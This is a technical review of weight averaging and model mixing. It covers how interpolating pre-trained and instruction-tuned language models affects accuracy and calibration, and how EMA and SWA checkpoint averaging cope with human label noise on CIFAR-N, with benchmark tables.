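For Qwen2.5-7B on BBH, accuracy stays near 55% from λ = 0.4 to 0.9, while expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 20.4% to 33.0%. Every mixture is more accurate than both the pre-trained and tuned models, by up to 1.7 points. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, mixtures are more accurate than both models up to λ = 0.7. The paper emphasises a gain of more than four points over the tuned model, but tuning had lowered accuracy on this benchmark, and the gain over the pre-trained model is just under two points. On BBH, no Gemma-3-12B mixture beat the tuned model's accuracy of 63.3%.

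The paper also reports that larger models gain more, which holds for Gemma-3 but not for Qwen2.5. In Gemma-3, the best gain over the tuned model on MMLU-Pro was about one point at 4 billion weights and about four at 12 and 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, the 3-billion model gained five points and the 7-billion model less than three.

The calibration gain may be smaller than the curves suggest, because ECE jumps abruptly at λ = 1, the tuned model. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, ECE rises by 3.6 points between λ = 0.8 and 0.9, by 10.2 points between 0.9 and 1, and by only 1.5 points between 1 and 1.1. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, it rises from 8.0% at λ = 0.9 to 32.0% for the tuned model. The paper does not explain these jumps. Perhaps the researchers used a different prompt format for the tuned models than for the mixtures, though a chat template alone raised ECE far less in the six-model comparison. Some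 evaluation setting may well have varied, because two nearly identical mixtures of Qwen2.5-7B at λ = 0.8, one on the arc and one on the line, scored 58.0% and 36.4% on IFEval. Comparing mixtures with one another is therefore safer than comparing them with the tuned model. When only mixtures are compared, the Llama model has little overconfidence to remove, while the Qwen and Gemma curves still show a large effect.

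Raising λ above 1 exaggerates the changes that tuning made and damages the model. The MMLU-Pro accuracy of Gemma-3-12B fell to 29.5% at λ = 1.5 and to 11.6%, close to guessing, at λ = 2. ECE rose to 67.2%, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 55.8% to 0.6%.

### Averaging, or a better-calibrated parent?

An equal mixture of the pre-trained and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models has an ECE of 23.2% on BBH, only slightly below its parents' mean of 24.1%. The mixture is also 1.5 points more accurate than either parent, which is more than enough to account for the difference, so this result does not suggest that averaging itself improves calibration. If all three models are overconfident throughout, the parents' mean confidences are about 63% and 92%, and the mixture's is about 78%, almost exactly halfway between them.

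On MMLU-Pro, the same mixture has an ECE of 14.7%, lower than the 25.7% average of its two parent models. But the tuned model's ECE is again suspiciously high, at 45.1% compared with 26.6% at λ = 0.9, so much of the mixture's advantage over the average may come from that jump.

Mixing can act much like temperature scaling. If a cautious and a confident model rank the same option first, averaging their logits gives a confidence between theirs, as in the earlier example of models trained with and without label smoothing. For a question with two options, applying a temperature to the tuned model could give the same result. If the two models rank different options first, mixing may also change the answer, which is how it can raise accuracy.

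The Cambridge paper proposes a different theory, in which tuning drives the model into a sharp minimum and mixing moves it back towards a flatter region, which should improve calibration. The curves cannot distinguish this theory from the simpler account, because the flatter region also contains the better-calibrated parent model.

A pair in which the tuned model is the better-calibrated one can help to separate the two accounts. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, provide such a case with Laya, a model of 421 million weights that picks an answer option without writing any text. The released model had an ECE of 29.6% and a fine-tuned version 4.0%. Their equal mixture had 16.8%, exactly the mean of the two, although it was much more accurate than the mean of its parents. Moving back towards the starting weights therefore made calibration worse here. (The mixtures all kept the fine-tuned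 model's stored temperature, which may have suited them badly.)

A soup of several instruction-tuned models would be a more direct test. If all of them were overconfident and had started from the same pre-trained model, the soup would have no well-calibrated ingredient, so any fall in ECE larger than the gain in accuracy would have to come from averaging. Khan and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale, averaging four fine-tuned copies of Laya that differed only in random seed. The copies had ECEs of 3.4% to 4.5%, and their soup had 3.2%, a small difference on a test of about a thousand questions. This agrees with the result for the soup of 20 CLIP models, which was not substantially better calibrated than its ingredients. But the copies of Laya were already well calibrated, so the experiment could not show whether a soup corrects severe overconfidence.

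The other useful comparison is temperature scaling of the tuned model alone. The Cambridge researchers did not test this, but they argue against it on the grounds that it needs labelled examples for each task and cannot raise accuracy or improve open-ended writing. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) proposes a method, DACA, that does not need labels. It takes questions on which the two models choose the same option and fits a temperature that makes the tuned model's probabilities match the pre-trained model's.

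Tan and colleagues tested DACA on MMLU, an older and easier benchmark than MMLU-Pro. It cut ECE from 25.7% to 7.0% for the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.7% to 4.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 24.7% to 5.6% for Olmo2-7B. DACA removed most of the miscalibration by fitting one number with the pre-trained model as a reference, without mixing any weights or changing any answers. This favours the simpler account, in which the pre-trained parent supplies most of the calibration gain and averaging mainly adds a little accuracy.

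### Compared with training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to have calibrated confidence, either during the main training or as a repair after alignment. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses one such repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, as a baseline. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) builds calibration into the main training for mathematical reasoning and compares this with mixing.

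Their starting point is STaR, a method in which a model writes solutions to problems and then trains on those that reach the right answer. EPICAR also keeps the failed attempts. It trains the model both to write the correct solutions and to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given solution is correct. The model's confidence is then

c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Yeom and colleagues ran three rounds of each method on six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models. They then mixed each trained model with its pre-trained version, varying λ in steps of 0.2, and reported a mixture chosen for both accuracy and calibration. The table shows ECE on the MATH test problems, in per cent.

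| Model | Pre-trained | STaR | STaR, mixed | STaR with temperature | EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 84.1 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 51.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3-3B | 37.6 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 29.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 9.3 | 27.3 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 19.6 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 13.1 |

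EPICAR had a lower ECE than the STaR mixture for the four larger models and a higher one for the two smallest. It was more accurate for five of the six. Its most striking result was for Llama-3-3B, but that model solved only 8.6% of the problems, and its confidence ranked a correct solution above a wrong one just 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The model seems to have learned mainly to report low confidence, since most of its solutions were wrong. For Qwen-3-4B, confidence ranked the correct solution higher 84% of the time with EPICAR and 78% with the STaR mixture. Temperature scaling could not have produced that improvement because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

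This is a rather weak test of mixing because STaR seriously damaged calibration only in Qwen-3-4B, leaving little for the pre-trained weights to repair in the other models. The researchers also used models they had fine-tuned themselves, not released chat models, and measured confidence with a yes-or-no self-check, which differs from the probability of an answer option.

The table also compares mixing with temperature scaling, which the Cambridge experiments did not. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than mixing for all six STaR models and all six EPICAR models. The result depends somewhat on λ. For Qwen-3-4B, a STaR mixture at λ = 0.2 reached an ECE of 10.2%, below the 15.4% from temperature scaling, but it was 1.4 points less accurate than the STaR model. Temperature scaling is also limited here, because a higher temperature pulls a confident "yes" towards 50% but never below it. A model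 that is nearly always wrong therefore stays badly overconfident.

When the EPICAR models are mixed with their pre-trained versions, the parents' calibration again affects the mixture's. For Llama-3-3B, where EPICAR training had improved calibration, ECE rose from 10.8% to 16.7% at λ = 0.8 and to 30.1% at λ = 0.4. For Qwen-3-8B, however, the mixture at λ = 0.6 had an ECE of 11.2%, lower than either parent, while for Qwen-3-4B the mixtures at 0.6 and 0.8 had higher ECEs than both parents. Averaging itself may therefore affect calibration, but the effect is small and does not reliably help.

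### Open-ended answers

Most questions people ask chat models are not multiple choice. To test this case, Tan and colleagues had the tuned model write an answer and used the average probability of its tokens as the confidence. On TriviaQA, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 34.1%. When they had the pre-trained model read the same answer and used its token probabilities instead, ECE fell to 11.2%. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, ECE fell from 55.6% to 31.6%, which is still poor.

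Pre-trained models are thus better calibrated on open-ended questions too, which is a precondition for mixing to help there. A temperature fitted on labelled answers did better still, at 9.0% and 13.0%, but it transferred badly. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE was 8.9 points higher on average when the temperature came from a different dataset. A mixture needs no fitted temperature, which could be an advantage if its calibration proved more stable across datasets.

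The Cambridge researchers also tested mixtures on open-ended writing, but they measured variety, not calibration. Some mixtures of Gemma-3-12B gave answers that were both useful and more varied. On SimBench, which measures how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a group of people, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pre-trained model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one.

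### Choosing λ

Choosing λ to minimise ECE would usually put it at or near zero, giving up most of the instruction tuning. The Cambridge researchers instead choose the mixture with the highest accuracy and accept whatever ECE it has. They chose the best λ using the same benchmark results they report, which slightly favours the mixtures. This matters most on GPQA, where accuracy fluctuates by about a point between neighbouring values of λ.

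The suggested default of λ = 0.5 transfers well between multiple-choice benchmarks but not to instruction following. With spherical mixing, the most accurate λ for Gemma-3-27B was 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, 0.7 on GPQA and 0.8 on BBH, but the accuracy curves are so flat that using 0.5 throughout lowered accuracy by less than one point. On IFEval, the λ = 0.5 mixture of Gemma-3-27B scored 51.9%, compared with 80.6% for the tuned model. The mixture also lost more than ten points on the mathematics problems.

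Mixing also weakens the effects of safety training. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, the tuned Gemma model scored 86.4, the mixture at λ = 0.9 scored 58.2, and the equal mixture scored 43.3, almost the same as the pre-trained model. A developer who wants to keep a chat model's behaviour therefore has to stay close to λ = 1, where mixing reduces overconfidence least. Temperature scaling avoids this trade-off because it doesn't change the weights.

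## Accuracy experiments with human labelling errors

In the quadratic theory, averaging weights gives no special protection against wrong labels, because the average settles near the same mistaken fit as any network trained for long enough. Deep networks could behave differently because they tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. An average taken at the right time might therefore keep the patterns and lose many of the memorised errors. Two groups tested this on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that paid workers relabelled.

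### An EMA trained on 40% wrong labels

Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100N and on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, where about 40% of the labels in each set are wrong. They used the same recipe as in their calibration experiments, with 200 epochs and a smoothly falling learning rate. They used no technique designed for noisy labels and measured accuracy against the clean test labels.

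On CIFAR-100N, the EMA's accuracy peaked at 65.15% around epoch 100, when the learning rate was still about 0.4. It then fell as the learning rate shrank, levelling off at about 55.5%, the same as the SGD network's final accuracy. The EMA's advantage of almost ten percentage points over ordinary training therefore depended on stopping in the middle of the run.

On CIFAR-10N, the EMA reached 86.71%, compared with 78.09% for SGD. These figures include batch-normalisation recomputation, which added 1.0 point on CIFAR-100N and 0.3 on CIFAR-10N.

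Stopping EMA networks 20 or 30 epochs too early lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, whereas running to the end of the CIFAR-100N schedule lowered it by almost ten. Networks stopped at their lowest validation loss, between epochs 52 and 64, still reached 63.95% on CIFAR-100N, and the same rule gave 86.35% on CIFAR-10N.

### Comparison with methods built for noisy labels

Morales-Brotons and colleagues compared their results with those of eleven specialised methods. The EMA beat eight of them on CIFAR-100N and seven on CIFAR-10N. The methods it beat on both datasets include Co-teaching, in which two networks pick training examples for each other.

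The methods that did better are more elaborate. DivideMix trains two networks, treats examples with a low loss as correctly labelled, and replaces the labels of the rest with the networks' predictions. ELR+ penalises predictions that differ from those the network made early in training. PES stops training different layers at different times, and its "semi" version adds semi-supervised learning.

The best results have improved since then. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10N and 74.2% on CIFAR-100N. The method finds each image's nearest neighbours using DINOv2, an image model pre-trained without labels, and uses them to decide which labels to trust. The paper also lists results for two earlier methods, ProMix and LSL.

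*Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simpler method, RegCE, which combines ordinary cross-entropy training with a sudden drop in the learning rate, strong image distortions and an EMA. For CIFAR-N, the paper adds a second stage that keeps an image's label only if it agrees with the network's predictions on two distorted versions of the image, and treats the remaining images as unlabelled.

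| Method | Year | CIFAR-10N worst (%) | CIFAR-100N (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 77.69 | 55.50 |
| Co-teaching | 2018 | 83.83 | 60.30 |
| EMA alone | 2024 | 86.71 | 65.15 |
| ELR+ | 2020 | 91.09 | 66.70 |
| PES (semi) | 2021 | 92.68 | 70.36 |
| DivideMix | 2020 | 92.56 | 71.13 |
| RegCE with second stage | 2023 | 94.80 | 74.28 |
| ProMix | 2023 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| LSL | 2024 | 94.6 | 74.5 |
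| XMix | 2026 | 96.4 | 74.2 |

An EMA alone is now far behind the state of the art. On CIFAR-10N it misclassifies 13.3% of the test images, almost four times as many as XMix. Morales-Brotons and colleagues described their result as reasonably close to the state of the art. That description was already generous for CIFAR-10N and is no longer true for either dataset.

But the methods need different amounts of compute. The version of XMix that builds on ProMix trains two networks for 600 epochs and also needs the pre-trained DINOv2 model. The EMA needs one network and about 90 epochs, so it's a sensible default for someone who doesn't know whether their labels are noisy.

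The best accuracies have improved little since 2023. On CIFAR-10N, XMix is only 0.1 points ahead of ProMix. On CIFAR-100N, LSL is slightly more accurate than XMix, although Li and colleagues write that XMix beats all other methods there. RegCE with its second stage is about as accurate as both. RegCE is therefore one of the best methods for CIFAR-100N, and it uses an EMA, but the table does not show how much the EMA contributes.

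Results on Animal-10N suggest that simple recipes also cope fairly well with human labelling errors. The dataset contains photographs of easily confused species, and about 8% of its labels are wrong. RegCE without the second stage raised accuracy from 83.18% to 88.31%. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports 84.3% for a newer specialised method, and notes that several methods that do well on artificial noise do worse on Animal-10N, perhaps because their designers tuned them to artificial errors. RegCE used a ResNet-18 and the newer method a VGG-19, so the four-point gap between them can't be attributed to the methods alone. XMix, also with a VGG-19, reached 90.3%.

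### What the networks memorise

To test whether the EMA avoids memorisation, Morales-Brotons and colleagues split the CIFAR-100N training images into those with right and wrong labels and tracked how well each network reproduced both kinds. They compared the networks when each had fitted 90% of the correct labels. The EMA reached this point at epoch 99, when it had also fitted 28.8% of the wrong labels, while the SGD network took until epoch 142 and had by then fitted 68.2% of them.

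Of the roughly 20,100 wrong labels in CIFAR-100N, the EMA network had memorised about 5,800 and the SGD network about 13,700, although both had learned equally well from the correct labels. Matching the networks on correct labels is a good choice, because a network could otherwise memorise few wrong labels just by learning little overall.

Not every fitted wrong label is a memorised one, though, because a network can also learn the workers' habitual mistakes from similar pictures.

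The EMA's resistance to memorisation was temporary, as both networks eventually fitted all the wrong labels. The EMA's memorisation began to rise quickly at around epoch 100, just when its test accuracy peaked. The comparison also takes the two networks at different stages of training. A learning rate of 0.4 at epoch 100 implies roughly 0.16 at epoch 142 on the same curve. The SGD network trained for 43 more epochs, at this falling rate, before it matched the EMA on correct labels. Some of its extra memorisation could come from those epochs rather than from the lack of averaging.

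### Averaging, early stopping and the learning rate

Morales-Brotons and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of longer training from that of a lower learning rate. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise up to the EMA's best epoch, then continued one run with the learning rate still falling and another with it held constant. The EMA's test accuracy dropped only in the first run. Extra epochs alone therefore did little harm over this period, and the network memorised the wrong labels because the learning rate fell.

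A plausible reason is that many similar pictures support a correct label, while a mistaken label is often supported only by the picture it is attached to. At a high learning rate, the large steps for other pictures keep undoing the fit to a mislabelled example. Once the steps are small, the fit can last until the network sees the example again. Kang and colleagues found the same dependence on the learning rate with 80% random label flips on CIFAR-100. At a constant rate of 0.1, a ResNet-18 fitted the correctly labelled examples better than the wrongly labelled ones, but at 0.001 it fitted the noise faster.

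According to this explanation, the high learning rate provides most of the protection against wrong labels. Averaging removes much of the jitter that accompanies a high rate, so the network can be used before the rate is lowered.

If this account is right, averaging should also do little when the checkpoints come from the wrong part of the schedule. An experiment by Morales-Brotons and colleagues with clean CIFAR-100 labels is consistent with this. They cut the learning rate by a factor of five at epochs 60, 120 and 160 instead of lowering it smoothly. The EMA was never better than the final SGD network and only matched it near the end. They think none of the four learning rates was suitable for averaging.

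How much of the gain could early stopping provide without averaging? On CIFAR-10N, the appendix allows a rough estimate:

- An SGD network at epoch 200 had an accuracy of 66.22%. It had trained on 80% of the images, and this figure is for the other 20%.
- SGD networks from epochs 111 to 118, trained on all the images, scored 78.09% on the test set.
- EMA networks from epochs 109 to 124 of the same runs scored 86.71%.

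Early stopping seems to account for up to 12 points, minus whatever the larger training set contributed, and averaging adds almost nine more at about the same stage of training. The 78.09% baseline was therefore already an early-stopped network, so the EMA's advantage on CIFAR-10N is more convincing than if it had been measured against the network at the end of the run.

Early stopping apparently did not help SGD on CIFAR-100N, since the networks chosen on held-out images came from epochs 184 to 196. Checkpoints from the middle of the run had memorised less but were presumably too noisy for this to help.

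A fairer competitor than an SGD network from the middle of the run would be one whose learning rate drops suddenly just before training stops, which removes the jitter and leaves little time to memorise. RegCE similarly keeps the rate at 0.1 until the training loss stops falling, then cuts it to 0.001, and cuts it again a few epochs later. Kang and colleagues found that this schedule generalised better than a gradual decline.

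The best evidence that averaging helps even with a sudden drop in the learning rate is the test of all eight combinations of RegCE's three parts, on CIFAR-100 with 80% random label flips. Accuracy was 31.76% with none of the parts and 47.82% with all three. No other combination exceeded 45.05%, so removing the EMA from the full recipe must have lowered accuracy by at least 2.77 points. That is much smaller than the EMA's gain of almost ten points over ordinary training on CIFAR-100N, probably because the sudden drop and strong image distortions provide much of what an EMA would otherwise add. The noise in this test was artificial, and the EMA's contribution relative to the other two parts could differ with human labelling errors.

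Kang and colleagues instead attribute the EMA's benefit to a substantial contribution from early weights, which the network learned mainly from correct labels. This explanation is doubtful for most settings, because an EMA gives the earliest weights the least influence. It could be true only if the EMA effectively averaged over a large part of the run.

### Checkpoints that are worse alone and better together

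If averaging cancels part of what a network has memorised, the best checkpoints to average may not be the ones that do best alone. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Post-Hoc Reversal*. Engineers usually find the epoch at which a single network does best and only then apply weight averaging or other finishing steps. Ranjan and colleagues call this naive selection, which relies on the assumption that better networks also give better averages.

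Post-hoc reversal is a violation of that assumption. Let w_t be the weights after epoch t, and let s be an earlier epoch. There is a reversal between s and t if

error(w_t) ≥ error(w_s), but error((w_1 + … + w_t)/t) < error((w_1 + … + w_s)/s)

To see how this can happen, suppose a model has a single weight whose best value is 0, and the loss is the squared distance from 0. The first checkpoint is at 0.3, with a loss of 0.09. The next two are at −0.5 and 0.4, with losses of 0.25 and 0.16. Each is worse than the first, but averaging the three weights gives 0.067, with a loss of only 0.004. Later checkpoints can improve an average if their errors are in different directions.

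Ranjan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-N in eight runs of 100 epochs, with a smoothly falling learning rate. Their version of SWA averages one checkpoint per epoch, starting from the first, so the only choice is when to stop. They also propose post-hoc selection, which chooses the stopping epoch by the averaged model's validation score.

On the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, the weight average over epochs 1 to t kept improving between epochs 5 and 50, while the individual networks got worse. Single networks had their lowest error, 46.84%, at around epoch 10, and their error rose to 49.67% by epoch 24. An ensemble of eight SWA networks had an error of 44.30% when each average stopped at its single network's best epoch, but 42.88% when the averages ran to epoch 24.

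The table gives test errors in per cent for one SWA network. FMoW is a set of satellite photographs classified into 62 kinds of land use.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Single checkpoint | SWA, naive selection | SWA, post-hoc selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0 | 9.75 | 9.09 | 9.10 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9 | 19.20 | 17.08 | 16.95 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17 | 28.63 | 27.13 | 24.84 |
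| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40 | 46.84 | 46.12 | 44.14 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0 | 33.83 | 32.67 | 32.69 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40 | 58.68 | 54.94 | 53.18 |
| FMoW | few | 43.20 | 42.69 | 39.92 |
| FMoW, shifted test images | few | 49.32 | 49.70 | 46.75 |

With clean CIFAR labels, post-hoc selection made no difference. With the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, naive selection gained only 0.7 of a possible 2.7 points.

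The test labels in the CIFAR-N rows are as noisy as the training labels, so these errors cannot be compared with the clean test accuracies of Morales-Brotons and colleagues. A perfect classifier would have an error of 40% on the worst labels, and an error of 44.14% is only about four percentage points higher.

Noisy test labels also shrink the differences between models. If the mistakes were random flips with probability ε among K classes, a model with true accuracy a would agree with the test labels at the rate

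agreement = a·(1−ε) + (1−a)·ε/(K−1)

With ε = 0.40 and K = 10, each point of true accuracy changes the agreement by 0.56 points, so the 2.7-point gain on the worst labels would correspond to about 4.9 points of true accuracy. The same correction gives gains of 2.5 points for the majority-vote labels and 4.7 for one worker's labels, against 0.65 on clean data. The benefit would grow with noise, though this is not visible in the raw figures. These values are rough because human mistakes are not random flips.

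On FMoW, whether averaging helped or did harm depended on how the epoch was chosen. The single networks had their lowest validation loss after only two epochs, and averaging those two checkpoints and fitting a temperature raised the test loss from 1.583 to 1.627. Choosing the epoch by the average's own loss lowered it to 1.554. Most labels in FMoW are correct, but a photograph often does not show enough to determine the label, for example whether a building is a school. This ambiguity has a similar effect to wrong labels because the training label is partly random given the photograph.

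Part of this failure comes from starting the average at epoch 1. If training stops after two epochs, the nearly untrained first checkpoint makes up half of the average, while after 50 epochs it makes up 2%. Standard SWA starts late and would leave it out. Post-hoc selection may gain both by including useful later checkpoints and by diluting bad early ones, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. Naive selection also raised the error by 0.93 percentage points on each of two datasets, out of nine further text, tabular and graph datasets that Ranjan and colleagues tried. Both involve classifying networks of people, and post-hoc selection brought the error slightly below that of the single networks.

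Experiments on FMoW by Ranjan and colleagues independently support the learning-rate account. They compared a constant learning rate with two declining schedules. The constant rate produced the worst single networks but the best results after averaging. The temperature-scaled loss of the averages kept improving late in training only with the constant rate.

Model size can produce a reversal too. On the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, single ResNet-18s had their lowest error at about a sixth of the standard width. For ensembles of SWA networks, the best width was about five times larger. Someone who compared only single networks would conclude that a small network was safer with noisy labels and miss the better result from averaging larger ones.

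### Why the average forgets some wrong labels

Ranjan and colleagues think correct labels influence the weights steadily during training, so averaging preserves their effect. In their view, wrong labels push the weights in different directions from one epoch to the next, so averaging partly cancels their effects.

They tested this by counting how often a network changed its prediction for a training image from one epoch to the next. On the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, predictions flipped about twice as often for mislabelled images as for correctly labelled ones. During the epochs with a reversal, the SWA network fitted more of the correct training labels and fewer of the wrong ones than the single network did. Later in the run, the SWA network also overfitted.

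The training errors are strong evidence that averaging removes some memorised mistakes. The flips are weaker evidence about the cause, because workers tend to mislabel pictures that are hard to recognise, and a network's prediction for a blurry truck might flip even if the label were correct. Comparing mislabelled pictures with equally difficult, correctly labelled ones would show how much of the flipping comes from the wrong labels.

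Random flips avoid this problem because they do not depend on how hard an example is. Ranjan and colleagues trained 16 small networks to separate two spirals of points, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. Each network's class boundary had spikes around mislabelled points, and averaging the networks' outputs removed most of the spikes. But each network had trained on a different random half of the points, so its data left out many of the wrong labels. The example shows that averaging cancels independent mistakes. Checkpoints from a single run all come from training on the same wrong labels, so averaging them can cancel fewer mistakes.

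### What clean validation labels add

The two groups used different labels to decide when to stop training. Morales-Brotons and colleagues chose the learning rate and the stopping epoch on the 20% of training images they held out, whose labels were almost certainly clean. On CIFAR-10N, the EMA's accuracy on these images was above 85%. If those labels had been noisy, a network could have reached that figure only by reproducing more than 60% of the workers' mistakes on images it had never seen.

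Their EMA therefore benefited from 10,000 clean labels. That is a lot for a dataset of 50,000 images, and a company with that many clean labels might prefer to train on them. This is not an unfair advantage over the other methods in the table, since, according to Ranjan and colleagues, validation sets for CIFAR-N typically have clean labels. But the results are optimistic for anyone who has only noisy labels.

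If validation labels were flipped at random, the more accurate model would still score higher on average, but it would take more images to detect the difference reliably. By the formula for agreement, models with true accuracies of 86.7% and 78.1% would agree with 52.6% and 47.8% of the noisy labels, so the gap between them would shrink from 8.6 points to 4.8.

Human mistakes can reverse the ranking. Suppose 60 of 100 validation images have correct labels:

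- Model A is right on 55 of these 60 images and on 30 of the other 40. It also repeats the worker's mistake on 4 images.
- Model B is right on 54 of the 60 and on 26 of the 40, and repeats the worker's mistake on 12 images.

Model A is more accurate, with 85 correct answers to model B's 80, but it agrees with only 59 of the noisy labels, while model B agrees with 66. Using these labels to choose between the models would favour model B, which has learned the workers' typical mistakes. This could also delay stopping, because a network learns more of those mistakes as training continues.

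Ranjan and colleagues used noisy validation labels because clean ones are expensive and sometimes do not exist. Post-hoc selection still improved the averages, so clean validation labels are not essential. The scores of averages also vary much less from epoch to epoch than those of single networks, which makes a good stopping point easier to find. But the test labels were noisy too. A model that repeated the workers' mistakes would have scored better in both selection and testing, so the results cannot show how much selecting on noisy labels reduced true accuracy.

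The constant-learning-rate control suggests another way to do without clean labels. If the EMA's accuracy does not fall while the learning rate stays high, the exact stopping epoch matters less. However, one would still have to choose the rate, and the control covered only the rest of a 200-epoch run.

### Averaging combined with noise-robust losses

Averaging could be redundant when the training method already resists wrong labels. Ranjan and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-N experiments with two such methods. ELR, a simpler version of ELR+, adds a penalty based on the network's early predictions. SOP gives the model extra parameters that can absorb the label errors.

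On the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, SWA with post-hoc selection lowered the error from 46.84% to 44.14% with cross-entropy, from 46.78% to 44.29% with SOP and from 46.94% to 44.03% with ELR. The gain was nearly the same for all three losses, so averaging still helped when SOP or ELR was used. Replacing cross-entropy with SOP or ELR made almost no difference to the error.

On the labels of one worker, SOP lowered the error of single networks from 28.63% to 26.91%. After averaging, its advantage over cross-entropy shrank to 0.34 points (24.50% versus 24.84%). Averaging and SOP seem to remove many of the same mistakes on these labels.

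With clean validation labels, the best specialised methods are far more accurate than an EMA alone, so weight averaging does not make them unnecessary. Ranjan and colleagues suspect that the losses differed so little in their experiments because their validation and test labels were noisy.

Many noisy-label methods also use averaged weights during training. Morales-Brotons and colleagues list the paper that introduced ELR among several that use an EMA as a teacher. Because the EMA is built into these methods, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of their other components.

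### Soups of separate runs

Soups have hardly been tested on human labelling errors. The experiments in this section all average checkpoints from a single run, and their results may not apply to soups. Checkpoints from the middle of a run have memorised only some of the wrong labels, whereas the models in a soup have usually finished training, often at a very low learning rate, and may all have memorised the same wrong labels.

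With post-hoc selection, combining the outputs of eight SWA networks lowered the error on the worst labels of CIFAR-10N from 44.14% to 42.88%, and on CIFAR-100N from 53.18% to 50.26%. Separate runs therefore still make different mistakes after weights are averaged within each run. Ranjan and colleagues combined only the outputs, although they could in principle have averaged the networks' weights too, since the networks had started from pre-trained weights. A soup might capture part of the gain while running one network instead of eight.

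There may be less left to gain when each run already has a good average. In the CIFAR-100N experiments of Morales-Brotons and colleagues, two SGD networks from different runs gave different answers on 38% of the test images, and two EMA networks on only 15%. On CIFAR-10N, the figures were 23% and 7%. Mistakes that all the runs share would survive in a soup. (These particular networks started from random weights, so a plain average of separate runs would probably fail anyway.)

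Low confidence is another possible problem, since noisy labels can make models less confident, much as label smoothing does. Label smoothing badly harmed the merged model when Yoshida and colleagues combined models for eight different tasks, but apparently did not harm soups for a single task.

Related work on changing conditions does not fill the gap. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) considers wrong training labels together with test images from a new source. One method it describes, SWAD, averages the weights at every step over a stretch of training chosen by validation loss, so it too averages along one run. SWAD may also be sensitive to the problem Ranjan and colleagues found, because with noisy labels the loss of single networks can start rising long before the average stops improving.

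CIFAR-10N is unusually well suited to testing soups because three workers labelled every image. One could fine-tune three copies of a pre-trained model, one on each set of labels, and average their weights. Where the workers made different mistakes, the models would learn different errors, which averaging can reduce. To be useful, the soup would have to beat a single model trained on the majority vote, which already cuts the share of wrong labels from about 18% to 9%.

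## Confidence after training on wrong labels

An EMA stopped in the middle of training memorises fewer wrong labels than ordinary SGD, which makes it more accurate on clean test images but can also make it underconfident. A network that doesn't memorise individual wrong labels can still reduce its training loss by lowering its confidence on every image to allow for the chance that its label is wrong.

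### How label noise lowers confidence

Let η be the rate of random flips among K classes, and p the probability that a given picture shows a truck. The picture can get the label "truck" in two ways. Either it shows a truck and keeps its label, with probability (1−η)·p, or it shows something else and a flip happens to produce "truck", with probability (1−p)·η/(K−1). The probability of the noisy label "truck" is the sum:

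q = (1−η)·p + η·(1−p)/(K−1)

With 40% noise, a network that learned q instead of p and memorised nothing would never be more than 60% confident. The EMA's accuracy on CIFAR-10N is 86.7%. A network with that accuracy and 60% confidence on every image would be underconfident by about 27 percentage points.

The shortfall is larger if the network is also unsure about some pictures for reasons other than noise. Suppose its confidence would average exactly its accuracy a if it allowed for no noise. Putting a in place of p gives its mean confidence on noisy labels, and the shortfall is

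a − q = η·(K·a − 1)/(K−1)

For a = 0.867, the shortfall is 34 points, and each extra point of accuracy adds 0.44 points to it. A method that makes a network more accurate by keeping it from memorising wrong labels therefore also makes it more underconfident, so the two promised benefits of averaging, robustness to label noise and better calibration, conflict here.

Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that the ideal network still picks the right class when some pictures are mislabeled more often than others, provided the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes and the correct label remains the most likely. However, the network spreads its probabilities more widely and is not calibrated against clean labels. In a small example, a network trained with 20% of the labels flipped was 98.4% accurate and one trained on clean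 labels was 99.2% accurate, but the first was clearly less certain.

Loss functions designed to resist label noise do not solve miscalibration. Mean absolute error, for example, is lowest when the network gives the most likely class a probability of 1. If 70% of the pictures of a certain kind show trucks, the network that minimizes this loss calls all of them trucks with 100% confidence, which is 30 percentage points too high.

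Few experiments report the direction of the calibration error. Khan and Misri (2026) report it in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, where they fine-tuned the option-picking model Laya on partly flipped labels and tested it on clean ones. After training on clean labels, Laya's mean confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% random flips, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below accuracy.

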